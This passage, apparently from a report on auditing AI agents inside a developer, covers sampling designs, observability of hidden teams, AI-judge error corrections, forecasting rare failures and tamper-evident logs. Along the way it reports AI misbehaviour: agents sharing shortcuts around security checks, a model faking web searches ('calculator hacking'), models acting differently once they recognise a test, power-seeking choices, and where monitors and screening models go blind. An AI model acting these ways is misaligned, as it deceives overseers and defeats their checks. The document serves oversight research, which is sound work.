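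According to *Multiple seed structure and disconnected networks in respondent-driven sampling* (2016), this estimator assumes that recruitment resembles a random walk through the network. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009), an assessment of studies in which participants recruit their own contacts, identifies three possible sources of error. The starting sample may still influence the results, participants may prefer to refer certain people, and the random walk allows repeat visits while a real study counts each person once. The last problem becomes serious when the sample is a substantial part of the population. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) develops an estimator that corrects for this problem and works best when the population size is known.

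Unlike these researchers, an auditor with good logs can choose contacts at random from the message records instead of relying on referrals, and can often get the total number of agents from the company's systems. The margins of error need more caution, because *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) found that the usual formulas made them far too small. Link-tracing cannot reach an isolated group unless one of the starting agents belongs to it, which is a good reason to choose the starting agents at random.

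### Watching shared channels

Agents that work together usually need to share something, such as a message board, a code repository or a job scheduler (which assigns tasks to computers). A complete log of a message board contains both sides of every exchange, whereas logs from a 10% sample of agents would contain both sides of only 1%. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests monitoring messages, changes to shared data, agents' commands to their tools, what they write to memory, and outcomes such as resource use.

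| Source | What it can show about a group | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of transcripts | Roughly how many members there are, if a transcript reveals membership | Most links between members |
| Link-tracing | Members within reach of the starting agents, and the links between them | Groups with no link to a starting agent |
| Message system | Every exchange sent through it, and when | Contact through files or other systems |
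| Code repository | Who changed a file, and in what order | Who read the file, unless the company logs that too |
| Job scheduler | Which agents started which jobs, and which jobs overlapped | The reasons for starting them |

A shared channel can be useful to an auditor even if it carries only some of the contact between members. Suppose a random 80% of the links in the 700-member group ran through the message board. A member with four contacts would have a 0.16% chance of having no recorded link, so the log would miss about one member of the 700. But if 50 members deliberately avoided the board, the log would miss all of them.

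Agents can also coordinate without communicating. If 700 copies of the same model meet the same obstacle, they may all get around it in the same way. An auditor would have to detect this from the outcomes, for example by noticing that the same unusual command appeared in 30 teams within a week.

### Working out hidden parts from visible ones

Sometimes an auditor can infer what one team is doing from its effect on another. In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering and monitoring systems, a system is called observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its full state, including the parts they don't measure, from the parts they measure over some period.

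Suppose team 1 keeps a queue of code changes that await review, and team 2's agents add the same number of changes to it every day. Let *x*₁ be the length of the queue and *x*₂ the number that team 2 adds per day. Then

*x*₁(*t* + 1) = *x*₁(*t*) + *x*₂(*t*)

*x*₂(*t* + 1) = *x*₂(*t*).

Suppose team 1's queue changes only because team 2 adds a fixed number of items each day. An auditor who watches only team 1 and sees a queue of 100 on Monday and 130 on Tuesday can work out that team 2 adds 30 a day. An auditor who watches only team 2 sees 30 items added each day but cannot tell, however long they watch, whether the queue holds 100 items or 10,000.

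The engineer Rudolf Kalman devised a general test for systems like this one, and *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) explains it. The observer writes down how each successive reading depends on the starting state, for as many readings as there are unknowns. For team 1, the first reading is 1 × *x*₁ + 0 × *x*₂ and the second is 1 × *x*₁ + 1 × *x*₂. The rows of coefficients, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not multiples of each other, so the two readings determine both unknowns. For team 2, both rows are (0, 1), so the second reading adds no information.

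The test shows only whether a system is observable, and some observable systems are much easier to observe than others. If only one in a hundred of team 2's changes reached the queue, the system would still pass, but an error of one in the queue's daily growth would cause an error of 100 in the estimate of team 2's output. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend measures that rank the possible measuring points. One such measure runs from 0, for an unobservable system, towards 1. It is about 0.15 for the original two teams and about 0.000025 for the weaker link.

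The test also assumes that the auditor knows the rules. Suppose reviewers remove an unknown number of changes from the queue each day. Growth of 30 could then mean that team 2 added 30 and the reviewers removed none, or that team 2 added 530 and the reviewers removed 500. *Observability of Complex Systems* (Stigter, Joubert and Molenaar, 2017) describes this problem in a model of influenza. The model has nine unknowns, and researchers measure only the amount of virus. Four of the unknowns can offset one another exactly, so no amount of this data would determine them, even though every other variable in the model affects the amount of virus directly or indirectly.

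If two identical agents add changes to the same queue in the same way, the auditor can infer their combined output but not how much each contributed. *Observability of Nonlinear Complex Networks in the Presence of Symmetries* (2013) gives a method for finding the extra points that must be measured in a network with this kind of symmetry.

### Choosing which teams to measure

With 40 teams there are about 1.1 trillion possible sets of teams to watch, too many to test one at a time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, proposed a shortcut that requires only a map of what affects what. The observer draws an arrow from one variable to another if the second appears in the equation for the first. In the two-team example, the equation for team 1's queue contains team 2's output, so the arrow runs from team 1 to team 2. The observer then finds the clusters in which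 every variable can reach every other by following the arrows, and measures at least one variable in each cluster that no arrow enters from outside. A single variable can count as a cluster. In the example, no arrow points to team 1, so the method correctly picks it.

In a company, an auditor using this method would observe the teams that depend on other teams' work but that no other team depends on. These teams accumulate information about the teams before them.

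Liu and colleagues proved that the number of such clusters is a lower limit on the number of measuring points. They then tested whether that many points, chosen by their method, would be enough. In 1,000 randomly generated systems of chemical reactions, the chosen points made the whole system observable in every case where the reactions were connected. In living cells, the method selected 96 of 1,668 substances in the bacterium *E. coli*, 99 of 1,060 in yeast and 293 of 2,763 in humans, or roughly 6% to 11%. Systems with linear rules often needed noticeably more points than the method predicted.

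An auditor may need to watch more than a tenth of a company to understand it. Liu and colleagues noted that noise would probably increase the number of measuring points needed, and later critics found that their number could be too small even without noise. Haber, Molnar and Motter (2017), in *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks*, simulated weights joined by springs. Based only on the map of which weights influenced which, one measuring point should always have been enough. With two weights and nonlinear forces, measuring worked only on the smaller weight. With four, they had to measure at least two, and the best two changed with the properties of the weights and springs, although the map stayed the same. Similarly, an auditor has to know how strongly a company's teams affect one another, as well as which ones do.

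*Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) warns that a set of measuring points that suffices in theory may still give poor results, and that placing enough sensors to observe all of a large network is often difficult or physically impossible. An auditor can instead try to estimate only part of the network. Liu and colleagues also showed how to choose a measuring point for one particular variable, which is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the measuring point to that variable.

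More recent methods use past data instead of exact equations to choose a few points that best represent the whole. In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes*, MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda (2024) simulated activity spreading through a social network of 62 dolphins. The average of four well-chosen dolphins closely followed the average of all 62, including its sudden jumps. The best sets included both well-connected and poorly connected members. Across 20 networks and four kinds of behaviour, optimised sets always tracked the average better than completely random ones, and they tended to leave out the largest hubs. An auditor who watched only the best-connected teams could therefore misjudge the average.

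### Inferring the behaviour of hidden agents

In *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the behaviour of hidden agents and the links between all agents. Their simulated agents were balls joined by springs, electrically charged particles, and Kuramoto oscillators, which pull one another towards a common rhythm. Five agents were always visible, and between one and five were hidden.

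The method estimates the hidden agents' movements from the visible ones. It then infers the links from all the movements, uses those links to improve the estimate, and repeats the process five times. With two possible types of link, random guessing would be right about half the time.

| System | Links between visible agents: 1 hidden, then 5 | Links between visible and hidden agents: 1 hidden, then 5 | Links between hidden agents: 2 hidden, then 5 |
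|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 99.7%, 93.1% | 98.4%, 75.9% | 79.0%, 57.0% |
| Charged particles | 79.5%, 66.6% | 71.1%, 54.7% | 53.2%, 51.7% |
| Oscillators | 91.8%, 68.5% | 88.6%, 58.6% | 55.3%, 51.6% |

Hidden agents make it harder to understand even the visible ones, and when half of the agents are hidden, estimates of the links among the hidden ones are little better than guesses. The method also requires the number of hidden agents. Gong and colleagues tested whether it could choose the right number from zero to five. When the true number was five, it was right 83.7% of the time for springs but only 24.7% for oscillators. In another test with springs, accuracy on the links among visible agents fell to 77.1% when there were three more hidden agents than the model allowed for.

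The greatest obstacle for an auditor is getting the training data. Gong and colleagues trained the method on 200,000 examples in which every agent was visible. When they withheld the hidden agents' movements during training, accuracy on the links between visible agents fell to 50% with four or five agents hidden. An auditor at the example developer would therefore need a period in which all 40 teams had kept complete records, and no such period exists if four of them have never logged anything.

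Even if such a period exists, the company may later change its rules. Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, tested how accurate a learned reconstruction remains after such a change. They simulated 17 sets of rules, such as models of epidemics and of competing species, on 14 networks. In each network of *N* members, they measured only about ln *N* of them and estimated the state of all the others. For the example developer, that would mean measuring three of its 40 teams. When the measured members were well chosen and the rules stayed the same, the typical error was about 3% of the full range of values.

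The results varied widely across sets of rules. On the dolphin network, a model trained on an epidemic had an error of 0.4% on the same epidemic and 5.5% on a model of nerve cells. Eleven of the 17 sets of rules formed a family in which such transfers often worked. In the other six, the links between members directly evened out the differences between them, and models trained on the main family did not transfer well to these six. Every model trained on a single set of rules had an error of about 28% or more on at least one other set. Training on several sets at once helped, and a model trained on the ten other members of the main family reduced the error on the nerve cells to 2.0%.

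This is encouraging for a company that makes small changes to a stable way of working, especially if the auditor has complete records from several earlier arrangements. It is much less so when the company introduces a new model or lets agents approve one another's code, because that can change how the teams affect one another. Masuda and colleagues also studied systems that had stabilised, while an AI developer's use of agents may be growing fast.

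An auditor can check whether a reconstruction still works by hiding the records of a few logged teams from the model and comparing its estimates with what those teams did. The auditor needs to repeat the check after every major rule change, and it gives weaker evidence about teams that have never kept a log.

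## Choosing which records to read and which tests to run

A simple random sample gives every transcript the same chance of being selected, but an auditor often knows beforehand that some runs are more likely to contain a violation. For example, an agent that can access the model's weights has more chances to break a serious rule than one that corrects spelling in documentation. The auditor can use this knowledge to get a better estimate from the same amount of reading, as long as they know each transcript's chance of being selected.

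### Reading some groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the records into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by the groups' sizes. Suppose the example developer's log is complete and 50,000 of the month's million runs had access to sensitive systems. These runs contain 1,800 of the 2,000 violations, a rate of 3.6%, and the other 950,000 contain the remaining 200, a rate of about 0.02%. The auditor can tell which runs had sensitive access but doesn't know either rate.

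A random sample of 2,000 transcripts from the whole log would give a margin of about ±0.20 percentage points on a true rate of 0.20%, which is nearly useless. If the auditor reads 1,000 transcripts from each group instead, the estimate is

0.05 × (rate in the sensitive sample) + 0.95 × (rate in the other sample),

and its margin is about ±0.10 points. Matching that with a simple random sample would take about 7,200 transcripts.

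The gain comes from reading a larger share of the sensitive group than of the other group. If the auditor split the 2,000 transcripts in proportion to the groups' sizes, 100 and 1,900, the margin would barely change. The most precise split, Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. Here that means about 800 sensitive transcripts and 1,200 others, which is only slightly more precise than an even split. The auditor has to guess the standard deviations in advance, but a bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

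Records can also have individual chances of selection. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, weights each record by one over its chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ.

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if sampled record *i* contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the record's chance of being sampled. A record with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten records like it. In the next example, software has marked 20,000 of the million runs as suspicious.

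| Transcripts | Number in the log | Chance of selection | Number read | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Others | 980,000 | 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 5 | 100 | 500 |

The estimated total is 2,000 violations, or 0.2% of runs. An auditor who left out the weights would divide 155 violations by 11,800 transcripts and report 1.3%, more than six times the weighted estimate.

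The five violations found among the ordinary transcripts account for a quarter of the estimate and most of its uncertainty. If the auditor had given each ordinary transcript only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being selected, the sample would contain no violations from this group about 61% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 1,500. Each violation from this group in the sample would add 1,000. The estimate would still be right on average, but any single audit could be far off.

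### Why a targeted search finds cases but gives no rate

Suppose the auditor reads only the 1,000 most suspicious of a company's one million transcripts and finds 400 violations. This may be the best way to find out what kinds of violation occur. But the other 999,000 transcripts had no chance of being selected, so no weighting can make the sample represent them. From this evidence alone, the total number of violations could be anywhere from 400 to 999,400.

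Also reading a small random sample of the other transcripts solves much of this problem. If a sample of 3,000 contains no violations, the rule of three limits the number of violations among those other transcripts to about 1,000, and the total to between 400 and about 1,400.

Tests of models have the same problem. As Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, automated red-teaming oversamples inputs that cause failures, so it shows how a model fails but not how likely the failure is.

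An auditor can search for failures and still recover a probability by keeping track of the shift, a method called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made a deliberately unsafe version of each model by altering its activations. They drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by

(probability of the answer under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version).

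The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer to that request. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model directly. It requires white-box access.

Their results also show that a single query is weak evidence of how a model behaves. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, using its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it made 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, an innocuous rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. An auditor therefore needs a good sample of both wordings and answers.

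Eshra and colleagues' method does not need the weights of the model under test. It finds, for example, the most extreme tenth of a set of inputs, generates more inputs like them, finds the most extreme tenth of those, and repeats the process. If 30% of the third set cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability of crossing it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But the inputs came from an artificial random process that assembles fragments of words, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

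### Letting an AI model read everything first

With a million transcripts, the auditor can have an AI model screen them all and ask people to check a random part. The screening model makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the rate. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it passes. If *θ* is the true rate of violations, then

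share flagged = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

*θ* = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the screening model flags 3% of transcripts, catches 80% of violations and passes 99% of clean transcripts. The true violation rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. If the model passes only 97.5% of clean transcripts, the true rate is 0.005/0.775, or about 0.65%. This 1.5-point drop in specificity changes the answer almost fourfold because nearly all transcripts are clean, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms, which make up about five out of six flags in the second case.

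Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99%, the true rate would be 2.9% if sensitivity were 70% and 2.2% if it were 90%. People should therefore check many clean transcripts to measure specificity. Even if they checked about 1,500 and the model passed 99% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be half a percentage point, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty as well as the usual sampling error.

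The correction also assumes that the screening model is equally accurate on everything it reads. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. A judge's score here is its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this score, so a low score magnifies every error. Fiedler found that using the same accuracy figures for both models can even reverse which of them appears better.

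This is a serious problem for an auditor measuring a trend. Suppose 2% of runs contain violations both before and after the example developer adopts a new model, but the screening model catches 80% of the old model's violations and only 50% of the new one's. An auditor who assumes an 80% catch rate for both will report a fall from 2% to about 1.2%. To avoid this error, people have to check a fresh sample of runs whenever the developer changes models.

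### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the screening model's net error directly. In prediction-powered inference, the auditor applies the screening model to every record, has people label a random sample, and subtracts the average error in that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

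*θ* = (share flagged) − (1/*m*) × Σ(AI label − human label),

where *m* is the number of records that people labelled, and a label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the AI flags 3% of the million transcripts. People read 2,000 transcripts at random and find 50 violations, while the AI had flagged 60 of the same 2,000. The AI therefore overcounted by 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 percentage points, and subtracting this from 3% gives an estimate of 2.5%. If the AI missed 10 of the violations and raised 20 false alarms, the margin is about ±0.54 points, compared with ±0.68 from the human labels alone.

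A poor screening model can make the estimate less precise. With the specificity of 97.5% and true rate of 0.65% from the earlier example, this estimate would have twice the margin of error of one from the human labels alone, because the AI's false alarms would add more noise than its correct flags removed. Fiedler describes a refinement called PPI++ that gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative.

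The auditor can also choose which transcripts people read. To estimate the rate most precisely in the first example, people should read about 335 flagged transcripts and 1,665 that the AI passed, which reduces the margin to about ±0.37 points. Most of the reading goes to transcripts the AI passed because the auditor already expects many violations among the flagged ones, and the main uncertainty is how many the AI missed among the other 970,000.

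Human labels have to come from a random sample of the records under audit. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when people label a different mix of records, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the AI labeller's false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same. An auditor who can draw a fresh random sample from the log has little reason to rely on that assumption.

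### When the screening model shares the fault

The screening model may come from the same developer as the agents whose records it reads, or even be the same model. If training has taught both to treat a certain shortcut around a security check as harmless, the agents will take the shortcut and the screening model will not flag it. Running the screening again would repeat the mistake.

Human checks can reveal a common kind of violation that the screening model misses, but they may not catch a rare one. If 200 of the month's violations are of a kind the model never flags, a random sample of 2,000 transcripts has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. People also need to label the transcripts without seeing the model's verdicts or relying on its summaries, or they may adopt its errors.

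Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that an AI judge fails to detect. A screening model from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with that system, though models trained on similar data could still share some. The auditor could also plant transcripts with known violations to measure the screening model's sensitivity, since a random sample of 2,000 transcripts would contain only about four violations if the true rate were 0.2%. But planted cases show only how well the model finds the kinds of violation the auditor has thought of.

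### Active testing

An auditor can also use the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. In active testing, a stand-in model predicts the answer to each possible test question, and the auditor gives a higher chance of selection to questions the tested model seems likely to get wrong. After each answer, the auditor can update the stand-in and the chances of selection. Weighting the results based on those chances keeps the estimate unbiased, as in the Horvitz-Thompson method.

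In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. They gave the stand-in a small initial set of answers and then stopped updating it. The stand-in could be a tenth of the size of the model under test. On four tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with the same number of randomly chosen questions, and random testing would need about 47% more questions to match it. The reduction in error was typically 25% to 50%, and sometimes reached 80%.

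The method failed on one combination of model and task because many of the questions were labelled with wrong answers. The larger stand-in steered the test towards questions with surprising labels, and wrong labels look surprising. Of the 45 questions with the most surprising labels, 75% were mislabelled, and removing questions like these solved the problem. Carelessly labelling a few odd transcripts could cause a similar failure in an audit.

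These experiments measured accuracy on questions with short, fixed answers, which are easier to predict than an agent's behaviour over a long task. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the method to longer answers by asking more questions from the groups where a model's answers vary most in meaning.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at a large scale

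A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before users send it a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of the users' queries from the test queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. Even if no answer in the test is harmful, some queries will have a higher *p* than others.

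They convert each probability into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

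Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the predictions were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the other forecasts must have had much larger errors. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

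In a separate test, they forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or other misaligned options in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were artificial, and the model might behave differently when it can act freely.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later ones. The method did much worse on real users' messages in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). Schwarzer and Niekum took messages that a public dataset had marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error,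 a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

They trace such errors to three sources. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also curve instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying source for an auditor is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. If one query in 10,000 uses a new method of attack, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, but a million queries will include about 100. The scores of ordinary queries may not help predict how the model will respond to these rare ones.

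Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. One version of this training barely changed the model but reduced the squared error on the toxic messages about threefold. They caution that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so an auditor would need other tests to check the result.

Angell and colleagues had a better result when they used 30% of a set of reworded harmful requests to forecast the worst-case risk for the other 70%. That test was easier because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and both came from the same 309 original requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which predicts the success of many repeated attacks from a few, also warns that its forecasts may change if the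 queries do. An auditor can reasonably use these methods to warn of a danger that has not yet appeared, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety if users or agents may do something new.

### Natural records compared with artificial tests

Real records are better for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, while artificial tests are better for examining situations that have not yet arisen. An auditor can get some of the advantages of both by replaying real situations with a different model.

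Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared these rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

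Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For some kinds of forbidden content, the researchers could also compare the replays with a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. For this content, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts only 54%, close to chance. But many rates hardly changed between models, and for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the replays were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

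The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. GPT-5 models graded the replies of other GPT-5 models, so any shared blind spot could have affected both the predicted and actual rates, and agreement between those rates would not reveal it.

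Outsiders without private logs can replay public conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. No one has shown that replaying public conversations works for agents inside a company, whose tasks may be very different from public chats.

Replaying an agent run is harder because each command depends on files and other systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of commands in about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's own staff. When the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past command results and read-only network services, an AI judge mistook the simulation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. An auditor with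 good outside-the-box access could therefore use replays to compare an old and a new model on the example developer's actual tasks.

Replays are less useful for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this, but that cannot help if a new model has abilities that the old conversations never required. OpenAI still recommends targeted tests for extremely rare risks.

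### When models recognise tests

Artificial tests can also mislead an auditor because models often recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replayed conversations gave rates much closer to real use on both measures.

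A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the model mentions being tested, and acknowledges that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it.

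Recognising a test biases an estimate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1%, and another in which mentioning a test had limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. An auditor should also separate the two and measure the effect for the particular model and behaviour.

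The bias can be in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has inferred that its actions have no real consequences.

Suppose an agent at the example developer breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it believes are real and 0.2% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.38%. If it also mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in real work is 1.91%, about five times what the auditor measured. Running more tests would reduce the random error in the auditor's estimate but would not correct this bias.

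If the agent recognises every test, no weighting can correct the estimate, because the auditor has no observations of what the agent does when it believes the task is real. Those observations have to come from real records or from replays that the agent cannot tell apart from real tasks. Recognised tests can still help estimate a maximum, because an agent can show what it is able to do even when it knows it is being tested.

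## When the developer chooses what the auditor sees

A company that expects an audit may change its records, just as an agent that recognises a test may change its behaviour. The sampling methods described so far assume that the auditor draws the records at random and that the records are true. Either assumption can fail when the developer supplies the records, and the auditor often cannot tell from the records alone.

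### Missing, selected and false records

Suppose the example developer's agents edit files outside their assigned folder in 5% of runs, or 50,000 of the month's million. An auditor who reads 2,000 random transcripts from a complete and accurate log will find about 100 such runs and report a rate of 5%, give or take a percentage point.

Suppose a disk failure destroys 100,000 of the million transcripts. If the failure had nothing to do with what the agents were doing, the remaining transcripts will still show a violation rate of about 5%. But if the disk held the longest runs, and 14% of those contained a violation, the other 900,000 runs contain only 36,000 violations and the auditor will report 4%. Accidental losses can bias an estimate, but nobody chose the missing runs to change the auditor's result. The auditor can often judge the size of the bias by comparing the dates, teams and lengths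 of the lost runs with those of the rest. Even without that information, the true rate must be between 3.6%, if none of the lost runs contained a violation, and 13.6%, if all of them did.

If the log is intact but the company picks the 2,000 transcripts, it has 950,000 clean ones to choose from and can easily hand over a sample with no violations. If the auditor had drawn the same 2,000 transcripts at random, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 0.15%. Because the company picked them, the auditor knows only that at least 2,000 runs were clean, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99.8%.

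A company that selects clean transcripts can supply 2,000 of them whether its true violation rate is 0%, 5% or 50%, so a clean sample gives the auditor no reason to favour any of those rates, however carefully the auditor reads it. A well-meaning company that sends "typical" runs creates much the same problem, because the auditor does not know how the company's idea of a typical run relates to violations. A selected sample can still prove that something happened, as a targeted search can.

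False records are harder to deal with than missing ones. If someone at the company rewrites 40,000 of the 50,000 incriminating transcripts, a random sample will show a rate of about 1%, and the entire log will show exactly 1%. The worst-case bounds do not help, because they allow for missing records and none are missing. The auditor needs a second source that the same person could not alter, such as the file system's list of changes. The auditor can then check a random sample of transcripts against it.

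Outsiders have met such problems with online platforms. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes two cases at Meta. Researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with social scientists, and Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study of political polarisation. Neither case alone shows intent to mislead. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a case with stronger evidence of intent, from a Reuters investigation. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then deleted the advertisements that those searches returned. The regulators got genuine search results but could learn little from them about the scams that users were seeing.

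### Fixing the records before the draw

An auditor can prevent this kind of selection if the company fixes its records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will read.

The company first numbers every run and computes a digest of the whole log, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different digest, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The company can give the auditor the digest and the number of runs without revealing any transcripts.

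The auditor draws the sample only after the company has supplied a digest of the full log. To show readers that the draw was fair, the auditor can take the random numbers from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held the next day. The company hands over the selected transcripts, and the auditor checks each one against the digest without needing the rest of the log. The company can build the digest as a tree by combining the digests of single transcripts in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on. The auditor can then check one transcript in a million with about 20 intermediate digests, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

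The auditor and the company also have to agree beforehand on what happens when the company cannot produce a selected transcript. Suppose 100 transcripts in the sample of 2,000 contain violations, and the company reports that 20 of those 100 are lost. An auditor who leaves them out will find 80 violations in 1,980 transcripts and report a rate of about 4%. If the auditor instead counts every lost transcript as a violation, the rate is the correct 5%, and the company has no reason to lose transcripts.

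A company that computes its first digest when the audit begins could have altered the log before then. A tamper-evident log removes most of this opportunity. Whenever the company adds a transcript, it computes a new digest from that transcript and the previous digest, so each digest depends on everything before it. The company sends the latest digest to the auditor at regular intervals, such as every hour. If someone edits a 3 May transcript in June, every digest from that transcript onward will differ from the auditor's copy when recomputed, and the first mismatch shows which hour's records changed. The auditor can't recover the original transcript from the digests. Brundage and colleagues expect such logs across all of a company's infrastructure only at AAL-4, but a company could keep one for its agent transcripts much sooner.

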